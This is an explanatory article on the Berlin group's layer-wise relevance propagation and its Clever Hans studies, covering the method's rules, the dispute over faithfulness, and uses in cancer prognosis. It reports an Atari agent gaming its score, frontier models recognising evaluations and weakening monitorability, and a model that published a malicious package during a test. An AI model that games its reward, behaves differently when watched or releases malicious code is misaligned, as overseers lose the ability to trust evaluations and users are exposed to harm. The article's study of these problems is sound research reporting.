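# BIFOLD's influence on explainable AI and interpretability

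## The Berlin group and how its explanation method works

The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) is a public research institute for machine learning and data management at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). Some of its members work on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. Their best-known method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from a neural network's output and works backward through the layers, dividing the output among the parts that produced it. Each part's score, called its attribution, estimates how much that part contributed. If the parts are the pixels of an image, colouring each pixel by its score and laying the colours over the image produces a heatmap.

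The German government and the State of Berlin announced BIFOLD in January 2020. It merged two existing TU Berlin centres, the Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning, which had received federal project funding since 2014 and 2018 respectively. (BIFOLD's website dates the merger to 2019.) Volker Markl, a database researcher, and Klaus-Robert Müller, who holds the university's chair in machine learning, became its directors and were still co-directors in April 2026 (BIFOLD, 2026). Federal funding for 2019 to 2022 came to over 32 million euros (Bernstein Network, *Novel cutting-edge AI research Centre in Berlin is funded*, 2020). Since July 2022 the institute has had permanent funding of 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin (BIFOLD, *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*). Its staff grew from 87 in 2022 to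 almost 240 by September 2025 (Fraunhofer HHI, *Strong in research & excellently connected*, 2025). Only some of them work on explanation, while other groups study databases, satellite images or computer security.

Much of the work on LRP has come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI), an applied research institute a few hundred metres away. Wojciech Samek heads its AI department and is also a professor at TU Berlin and a Fellow of BIFOLD. Sebastian Lapuschkin works at Fraunhofer HHI, and Grégoire Montavon at BIFOLD. "The Berlin group" here means the researchers around Müller, Samek, Montavon and Lapuschkin, regardless of which of the three institutions employed them at the time.

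The group's founding papers are older than the institute. The LRP paper appeared in July 2015 and listed its authors' affiliations as Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin, the Charité hospital and universities in Seoul and Singapore. The first paper on "Clever Hans" models, which reach right answers through cues that merely accompany them, followed in March 2019. In an interview with Duppé in *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD*, Müller traced the work back further, to a 2010 paper. Yet a 2025 Fraunhofer HHI press release, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, credits the invention of LRP in 2015 to "TU Berlin/BIFOLD" and Fraunhofer HHI. There is some continuity, since Müller co-directed one of BIFOLD's predecessor centres from 2014, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*. But no institute named BIFOLD existed in 2015,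 so its funding cannot have paid for the method.

### The propagation rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of one image, with positive scores for pixels that speak for the class and negative scores for those that speak against it. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.) One first runs the network on the image and records the activation $a_i$ of every unit. The output score becomes the relevance of the output unit. Each unit $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, which is its activation times the weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it gets from all of them:

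$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The fractions for each $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output. This conservation property holds exactly if the units have no bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input. A bias term absorbs or adds some relevance.

This example uses a network small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two ReLU hidden units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 1$, and the output is $2h_1 + h_2 = 7$.

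The hidden units contributed 6 and 1 to the output, so they receive relevance 6 and 1. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. Their contributions to $h_2$ were 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 and −1. In total, $x_1$ gets 4 + 2 = 6 and $x_2$ gets 2 − 1 = 1. The relevance in each of the three layers sums to 7.

A much simpler calculation gives the same answer. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Multiplying each by the value of its input gives 6 and 1 again. Dividing every relevance score by its unit's activation turns the basic rule into the chain rule that computes gradients, so the two methods always agree for ReLU networks without biases. In such networks, LRP adds something only when it departs from the basic rule.

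When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores can grow without limit. Bach and colleagues therefore use a variant called the epsilon rule, which adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. As a result, some relevance is lost at every layer.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), a paper on automating LRP, points out that epsilon scores can still be noisy. That is a reason for using the gamma rule, which came after the 2015 paper. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+}$, where $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, so positive contributions count for more. With $\gamma = 1$ in the example, nothing changes at $h_1$, where both weights are positive. At $h_2$ the contributions become 4 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 1.33 and −0.33,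 and the inputs end with about 5.33 and 1.67. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches that of a rule that ignores negative contributions. Bach and colleagues had already offered a rule that weights the positive and negative parts separately and, in the extreme case, ignores the negative part.

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | 7 |
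| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ (far larger than in practice) | 3.5 | 0.875 | 4.375 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 5.33 | 1.67 | 7 |
| Positive contributions only | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Four of the five rows conserve the output, but they do not all agree. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and they showed that conservation alone does not guarantee a good explanation. Their example was a formula that conserves relevance but shares it by the absolute size of each contribution, so an input that lowered the score can misleadingly appear as evidence for it.

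### Whether LRP came first

The same Fraunhofer press release calls LRP "the first general method for systematically explaining neural decisions". The Berlin group's own earlier work is one reason to doubt that claim. In 2009, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues released *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which Müller dates to 2010, the year of its journal publication. The paper proposed a procedure for explaining single decisions of any classifier. The procedure takes the gradient of the predicted class probability with respect to the input features. If a classifier gives no probabilities, the procedure fits a substitute that imitates the classifier's labels and takes the gradient of the substitute instead.

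Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. Nine out of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract harm had negative ones. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a molecule more dangerous, but for steroids its gradient was just below zero, consistent with what toxicologists had established in 1983. The method was general and gave checkable explanations of individual cases. However, the experiments did not include neural networks, and Baehrens and colleagues cited work from 2008 that had explained single decisions of neural networks by leaving features out.

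Explanation methods for deep networks followed in 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs and computed how strongly the score of a class would react to a small change in each pixel. The resulting "saliency map" required only one backward pass through the network. The maps located objects well enough to enter a competition, with an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, although the network was trained without object positions. Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that the 2010 Berlin paper had used a similar technique. In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up parts of an image to see which ones the classification depended on. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical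 Networks*, introduced "contribution propagation", which explained individual classifications by a trained network and exposed unexpected behaviour in networks with high accuracy. Its purpose was close to that of LRP, which came two years later.

Bach and colleagues distinguished their method from gradient methods. A gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed, and it has no direct relation to the score itself. In the small network above, the gradients 3 and 1 sum to 4, so they do not divide the score of 7 into parts. LRP also needs no derivatives, and Bach and colleagues applied it both to neural networks and to an older family of image classifiers. These differences are real, but they do not make LRP the first general method. It is fairer to call it an early and adaptable way to divide a deep network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, with a total that one can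 check. The press release's claim would be better supported if it also credited Berlin with the 2010 paper.

### The dispute over faithfulness

A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong. The dispute is over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Researchers often test this by removing input features in order of their scores, starting with the highest. If the scores are faithful, the output should drop quickly.

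Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change. For some methods it hardly did. The worst case was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Its heatmaps showed crisp outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would, even when the weights in the upper layers were random.

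Leon Sixt and colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin raised this problem with LRP directly in 2020. They examined methods that replace the gradient with modified rules, including several variants of LRP, and found that nearly all of them produced explanations that did not depend on the later layers. Their mathematical argument concerns rules that pass down only positive shares. As a simplified example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third to the neighbouring unit in the layer below. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer and 0.56 to 0.44 after two. After five layers, the difference is only 0.004. Relevance that starts on the right ends up split almost the same way, so the heatmap barely depends on which output it was meant to explain.

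This argument does not apply to the basic rule, because its shares can be negative. If each unit passes down shares of 2 and −1, the total is still constant, but the difference between left and right triples at every layer. This preserves the information but also amplifies any noise. Users therefore face a trade-off, because the variants that give clean heatmaps are also the most at risk of losing information from the upper layers. Users of LRP commonly respond by choosing different rules for different layers, which helps, but they still have to justify their choice.

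The group's main answer came in 2023, when Alexander Binder, a co-author of the 2015 paper, criticised the randomisation test itself in a paper with Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller, Samek and others. Randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact, and a channel with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output of the partly randomised network. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues also found that uninformative, noise-like maps can do very well on the test, and that the test ranks methods differently from tests that remove features. However, I don't think these results amount to a defence of every LRP rule.

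The argument about shrinking differences does not rely on the randomisation test, so it remains an objection to the positive-only rules even if the test is a poor way to rank methods.

LRP often does well on tests that remove features. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) evaluated explanations of models of gene activity in cells by masking genes in order of their scores, and LRP was the most faithful method on every model tested. This is evidence from a new field, but this type of test goes back to Samek and colleagues, so a critic could fairly ask for results on a test developed elsewhere.

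### Extending the rules to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, raised a new problem because the LRP rules above assume fixed weights and changing activations, while attention layers multiply factors that both depend on the input. These layers first multiply two sets of activations, "queries" and "keys", to score each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words). A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer multiplies those weights by a third set of activations, the "values".

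Earlier attempts had reused the standard rules, which led to unstable scores or broken conservation. In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller, avoided these problems by treating the attention weights as constants and passing relevance only through the values. This variant is called CP-LRP. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues objected in *AttnLRP* (2024) that it ignores part of the computation. They all worked at Fraunhofer HHI, and two of them, Samek and Thomas Wiegand, also listed BIFOLD as an affiliation. Their method, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the two factors of a multiplication and approximates softmax as linear around the current input.

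Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. They reported that its attributions were more faithful than those of existing methods and took about as much computation as a single backward pass. The method also scores units inside the network. In one demonstration, they used these scores to find the neuron behind the output "Arctic". Switching it off and activating others changed the output to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

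*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of three numbers to show that the equal split violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks which compute the same function should get the same explanation. For example, if a network computes the product of 2, 3 and 4 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the split gives 12 to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each, even though the output is still 24. A score of 8 each would also sum to 24 and would not depend on the order. Earlier researchers had found the same kind of failure in LRP's treatment of other layers, and had repaired one case by merging layers before computing the explanation.

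To test whether this matters beyond arithmetic, You and colleagues built two small attention networks without softmax, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Both reached about 85% accuracy, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, where an invariant method would give 1. The scores also had almost no correlation with leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and measures the change in output (0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other). Integrated gradients, a rival method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input, was invariant but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not guarantee a good explanation.

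A second experiment used BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On short texts, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which You and colleagues took as a sign that the softmax rule introduces error. On longer reviews the two methods were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25.

How damaging this is depends on how much one trusts leave-one-out, the standard You et al. used to judge both LRP variants. They also ran the removal test, which compares the output when the least relevant words are removed first with the output when the most relevant are removed first; a larger gap is better. On the long reviews, both LRP variants ordered the words better than leave-one-out, with gaps of 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP against 3.14. Leave-one-out probably did worse because long reviews are repetitive, so deleting any single word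 changes little.

The failure of invariance is harder to dismiss because it follows from the rule itself, though how far it applies in practice is less certain. The digit networks had no softmax, whereas an ordinary transformer has one between the two multiplications, so they can't simply be reordered. One can also argue that explanations should be allowed to differ when the computations differ, if the aim is to learn how a particular network reaches its answer. That argument does not apply to someone who reads the scores as facts about the input, such as a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered.

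## Clever Hans predictors and what they imply for AI safety

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face, and that it answered correctly only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer.

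The Berlin group's "Clever Hans predictors" are models that, like the horse they are named after, rely on cues that happen to accompany the correct answer. Ordinary tests usually miss this flaw, so it matters for AI safety as well as for image recognition.

### The horse classifier and the pinball player

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and separates the summaries with a linear boundary. In the preprint, their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for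 the Fisher vector classifier, although the network was well ahead over all 20 classes (72.12% against 59.99%).

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about one-fifth of the horse images carried a copyright tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse in their example, and the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled a car. The classifier then labelled it a horse.

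It also recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the image, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The network, by contrast, relied on the boat's outline and still found evidence of a boat in the wreck.

The same paper examined networks that had learned to play Atari video games. A network playing Pinball scored better than humans, but its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would soon have ended the game with a "tilt". In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the network learned to dig a tunnel at the corners of the wall, a strategy that people also use. The heatmaps showed relevance shifting from the ball and paddle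 to these corners during training, but maps made from plain gradients did not show this shift.

The horse classifier and the pinball player, both of which Lapuschkin and colleagues describe as cheating, failed in different ways. The classifier relied on a copyright tag that had nothing to do with horses, so it would fail on photographs without the tag. The pinball player did maximise its score, and the fault lay in the game, which rewarded nudging the table. AI safety researchers call this second kind of failure specification gaming, and it can persist even when test conditions exactly match the conditions of use.

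### Finding odd strategies in a large dataset

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the copyright tag, which is impractical for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups them by spectral clustering. A person then only has to inspect a few typical heatmaps.

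Spectral clustering links similar heatmaps, with stronger links for closer matches, and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the heatmaps fall into $k$ groups with no links between the groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses such jumps to tell how many distinct strategies a classifier has.

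SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horse images. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a copyright watermark, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. Most horse images had no watermark, and the classifier had other ways of recognising them, so Fraunhofer HHI repeats a common simplification when it describes the model as identifying horse images by the watermark instead of by the animals.

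SpRAy also found a flaw in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, which is the best evidence in the paper that SpRAy can reveal flaws that people miss when they look at heatmaps individually.

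### Flaws in shared base models

Both image classifiers had learned from labelled examples, but many current systems start from a base model trained without labels for the final task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for Clever Hans behaviour in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a preprint of a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. All but one of its authors from Berlin's universities listed BIFOLD as an affiliation, so this work, unlike the 2019 paper, is the institute's own.

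Their main tool was BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of image regions, one from each image. They applied it to CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and to SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to recognise altered versions of the same image. CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

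To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of each model and changed the test images so that the cue no longer helped. For trucks, they put the logo on every image. For fish, they kept only images with people in them and rebalanced the classes. They also tested systems that detect manufacturing defects, where the cue was very fine detail, and shrank the images with a better method that smoothed this detail away.

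| Model and task | Cue | Original test | Cue no longer useful | Same condition after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Text logo | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% | none reported |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% | none reported |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

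The percentages are accuracies. The defect detectors have F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct and have a maximum of 1. Most models remained useful after the change, but an average can hide a serious failure. D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares each image with defect-free examples, missed 4% of defective items before the change and 26% after it, even though image quality had improved. For comparison, a model trained with labels lost only 0.6 percentage points on trucks and 2.0 on fish.

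The repairs in the table were simple. For CLIP, the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. For the defect detectors, they blurred the input. Both repairs required knowing the cue first.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the problem more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching random crops of an image, and a person in the middle of the picture makes two crops easy to match. CLIP learns from captions, which often correspond to text or faces in the image. If this is right, collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the flaw. In their preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues also claim to be the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. The claim is true of the base models, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the effect in every anomaly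 detector it examined.

#### How the flaw spreads

A base model turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the system built on top usually sees only those numbers. If that system is a linear classifier with weights $w$, its scores for two images can differ by at most

$$|w \cdot \phi(x) - w \cdot \phi(x')| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert .$$

If the base model gives two X-rays almost the same numbers because both contain text, the classifier will give them almost the same score unless its weights are very large. The classifier also cannot recover details that the base model has discarded.

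Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which they used to build a COVID-19 detector from two collections of chest X-rays. The collection from the US National Institutes of Health contained only negative cases, while the one from GitHub contained both positive and negative ones. The detector was 88.6% accurate overall and gave false alarms on 14% of the negative scans. All the false alarms were on GitHub scans, affecting 10 of the 25 negative ones in the test (40%). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-positive scans as similar because of text printed on them. Many negative GitHub scans probably had similar text, so the detector could not distinguish them from the positive ones.

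BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* states that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and calls such base models "a single point of failure". The base model is therefore worth repairing, since otherwise every developer who uses it has to find and fix the same flaw. The statement also mentions GPT and Llama, but the study tested only image models. Its findings make a similar problem in language models plausible but don't show that it exists.

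### Repair is harder than detection

Most proposed repairs change the final classifier instead of the base model, with mixed results. A-ClArC, which Berlin researchers published in 2022, finds the direction in a network's internal activations that corresponds to the cue, then adds it to the training examples so that the cue no longer distinguishes the classes. In a test reported in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which proposes a competing method, A-ClArC made the model less dependent on the cue but also less accurate on images both with and without the cue.

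Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods for correcting Clever Hans predictors under difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and a cue that almost always accompanied the right answer. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which changes an image just enough to flip the model's answer, has a "teacher" judge whether the change should have mattered, and adds the corrected example to the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also reported that CFKD beat the alternatives on five datasets. However, Bender was the lead author of the original CFKD paper, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in the method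 would be more convincing.

Almost all the other repairs need labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy and found that it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images lacked it, which are the cases where a person would most need help. Having so few images without the cue also made it hard to tell which version of a repaired model was best. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls detection well established and repair an open challenge, but SpRAy's difficulties suggest that detection isn't fully solved either.

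### From Clever Hans to AI safety

The argument for AI safety starts with a limit on what a test can show. Suppose a model could have learned either the intended rule or a rule based on the cue. Their test accuracies can differ only because of examples on which they give different answers, so

$$|A_{\text{intended}} - A_{\text{cue}}| \le p,$$

where $p$ is the share of test examples on which the rules disagree. If the test comes from the same source as the training data, the cue accompanies the right answer in both, and $p$ is small. With $p = 0.01$, the two accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, and a larger test from the same source does not change that. In a new setting where the rules disagree half the time, the difference could be as large as 50 points. A good score on the first test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in the second.

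One remedy is to change the test so that the rules give different answers more often, but this requires someone to suspect the cue. In the COVID-19 example, comparing accuracy on the two collections would have exposed the problem, but only to someone who knew where each scan came from. The other remedy is to look inside the model with a method such as BiLRP, which needed no information about the source of the scans. The two work best together. In the horse case, the heatmap suggested that the tag mattered, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed this.

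For AI safety, the argument implies that a model can behave well in every evaluation but differently in use, and that more evaluation of the same kind cannot rule this out. The Clever Hans studies support this well, but they do not show how common or how harmful the difference will be. They also give no reason to expect a model to work against its users, since a horse classifier that relies on a copyright tag just makes more mistakes when the tag is missing from the images.

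#### Limits of heatmaps

A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output, but not why. In the pinball case, the heatmaps showed that the flippers did not matter, and the researchers discovered the nudging by watching the games in which those heatmaps occurred. A heatmap that highlights text on an X-ray does not show whether the model responds to the text's presence or its content.

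The known cases also involve cues that people could recognise once they saw them. With SpRAy, a person must decide whether a group of heatmaps reflects a sensible strategy, which is easy for a copyright tag but may be impossible for a pattern with no familiar name. The defect detectors are a partial exception, because ordinary heatmaps showed only some unexplained relevance in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues identified the cue by splitting the relevance scores across coarse and fine detail as well as across pixels, but they first had to think of examining the level of detail.

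#### Models that recognise a test

A harder problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

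The horse classifier applied the same rule to every picture, so testing it on pictures without the tag was enough to expose it. For a model that recognises tests, the cue can be the test itself. Any new evaluation that still looks like an evaluation contains that cue, so $p$ may stay close to zero for every test that developers can build. This weakens the first remedy and strengthens the case for looking inside the model, but the Clever Hans studies do not provide a method for doing so. A heatmap might highlight the words that made a scenario look artificial without showing whether the model would have acted differently if those words were absent.

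A model may also notice a test without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test awareness, and in 43% of audit transcripts it found signs linked to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, the 96% and 43% figures are reasons to trust the tests less, but they do not show that the model behaves worse when no one is testing it.

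### What the group and others conclude

Reviews mostly treat Clever Hans behaviour as a reliability problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates it with a shortcut, meaning a feature that a model uses instead of the relevant one. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* extends the term to language models that pick up on patterns in prompts, and to safety-critical systems, but it still focuses mainly on models that score well on tests and fail in new conditions.

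Some researchers outside the group make a more direct connection to AI safety. In *KI außer Kontrolle?*, a September 2026 article in 1E9, Celine Spannagl of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation argues that recent cases of AI systems hacking and deceiving make research on explanation urgent. In one of these cases, a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. The article's example of a model that is right for the wrong reasons is much simpler. Skin-cancer detectors treated pen marks and rulers in photographs as signs of melanoma. Success at exposing this kind of error does not show that the same methods can explain why an agent kept hacking.

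In their institutes' statements, Müller and Samek focus more on reliability and do not discuss a loss of human control over AI. Müller called the Clever Hans effect in unsupervised learning "a cause for concern" because so many applications depend on this kind of learning, and presented explainable AI as a way to detect and address the effect. Samek compares a neural network with an Airbus, whose engineers must understand and document the function of every part, while the role of individual neurons remains largely unclear. Fraunhofer HHI presents the group's newer work on this problem as a step towards auditable and controllable AI, especially where safety is critical. The 2019 paper was meant to caution against excitement about machine intelligence, since its examples showed models that had learned less about their tasks than their scores suggested. AISI has almost the opposite concern,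 that capable systems may do things their monitors fail to catch.

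## Citations and use in science, medicine and industry

Applied researchers mostly use SHAP or LIME, rather than LRP, to explain a model's output. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages how much each feature adds to the output across all possible orders of adding the features. Two other alternatives are Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of an image network to draw a coarse heatmap.

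The small network used earlier to explain LRP also shows how SHAP differs. The output is zero when both inputs are zero. Setting $x_1 = 2$ first raises the output to 6, and then setting $x_2 = 1$ adds 1. In the opposite order, $x_2$ adds 2 and $x_1$ adds 5. SHAP averages each input's contributions over the two orders, which gives 5.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. The basic LRP rule gave 6 and 1. Both pairs sum to the network's output of 7.

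An exact SHAP calculation generally requires the model's output for all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ features. For 350 medical measurements, the number of combinations has 106 digits, so software has to approximate. LRP needs only one backward pass, but it requires access to the inside of a network and a suitable rule for every kind of layer. SHAP works with any model because it uses only the outputs, which probably matters more than speed to a hospital that predicts survival with decision trees.

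### What citations and prizes measure

Researchers usually compare the influence of such methods by citation counts, but databases differ in what they include, so only counts from the same database on the same day are comparable. Counts also don't distinguish people who used a method from those who mentioned it in passing. In *AI-powered spatial cell phenomics enhances risk stratification in non-small cell lung cancer*, Schallenberg, Dernbach and colleagues (2025) cite the 2019 Clever Hans paper because the problem it describes affected how they built their models, but they did not use LRP. They also cite it for a statement about which tumours respond to immunotherapy, which must be a numbering error.

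Müller has been on the "Highly Cited Researchers" list every year since 2019, and BIFOLD reported that both he and Samek were on the 2025 list. Such lists are not a specific measure of influence on explainable AI, because they reflect a researcher's whole output, and Müller has also published widely on chemistry and brain research.

In December 2025 Müller won the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize for 2026, the highest honour for researchers in Germany. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which awards the prize, first cited Müller's work in the 1990s on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. It then mentioned deep neural networks and described Müller's "more recent work" as laying the foundations for explainable AI. It also praised the use of machine learning in physics and chemistry, but did not mention LRP by name.

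### Predicting cancer survival

The best-documented medical use of LRP comes from the Berlin group and its partners. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, including Montavon and Müller, trained a neural network on data from 15,726 patients at University Hospital Essen, covering 38 kinds of cancer. The network used up to 350 variables per patient, such as blood tests, other illnesses, mutations and the amount of muscle visible on a CT scan.

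The usual measure for such predictions is the concordance index (C-index), the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over cancer types, the network reached 0.75, against 0.56 for standard tumour staging. A simple statistical model with ten variables reached 0.69. The two comparisons used somewhat different sets of patients, but they suggest that most of the gain over staging came from using more data rather than from the neural network.

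Keyl and colleagues applied LRP afterwards to divide each patient's predicted risk among the variables, so it did not contribute to this accuracy. They chose it because it gives robust explanations for individual patients with little computation. They found that 114 variables accounted for 90% of the network's decisions, and that the same measurement could affect the predicted risk very differently for different patients. A high level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, raised the predicted risk most when the patient also had few blood platelets. Of 8,294 pairs of variables, 1,373 showed a statistically significant interaction of this kind.

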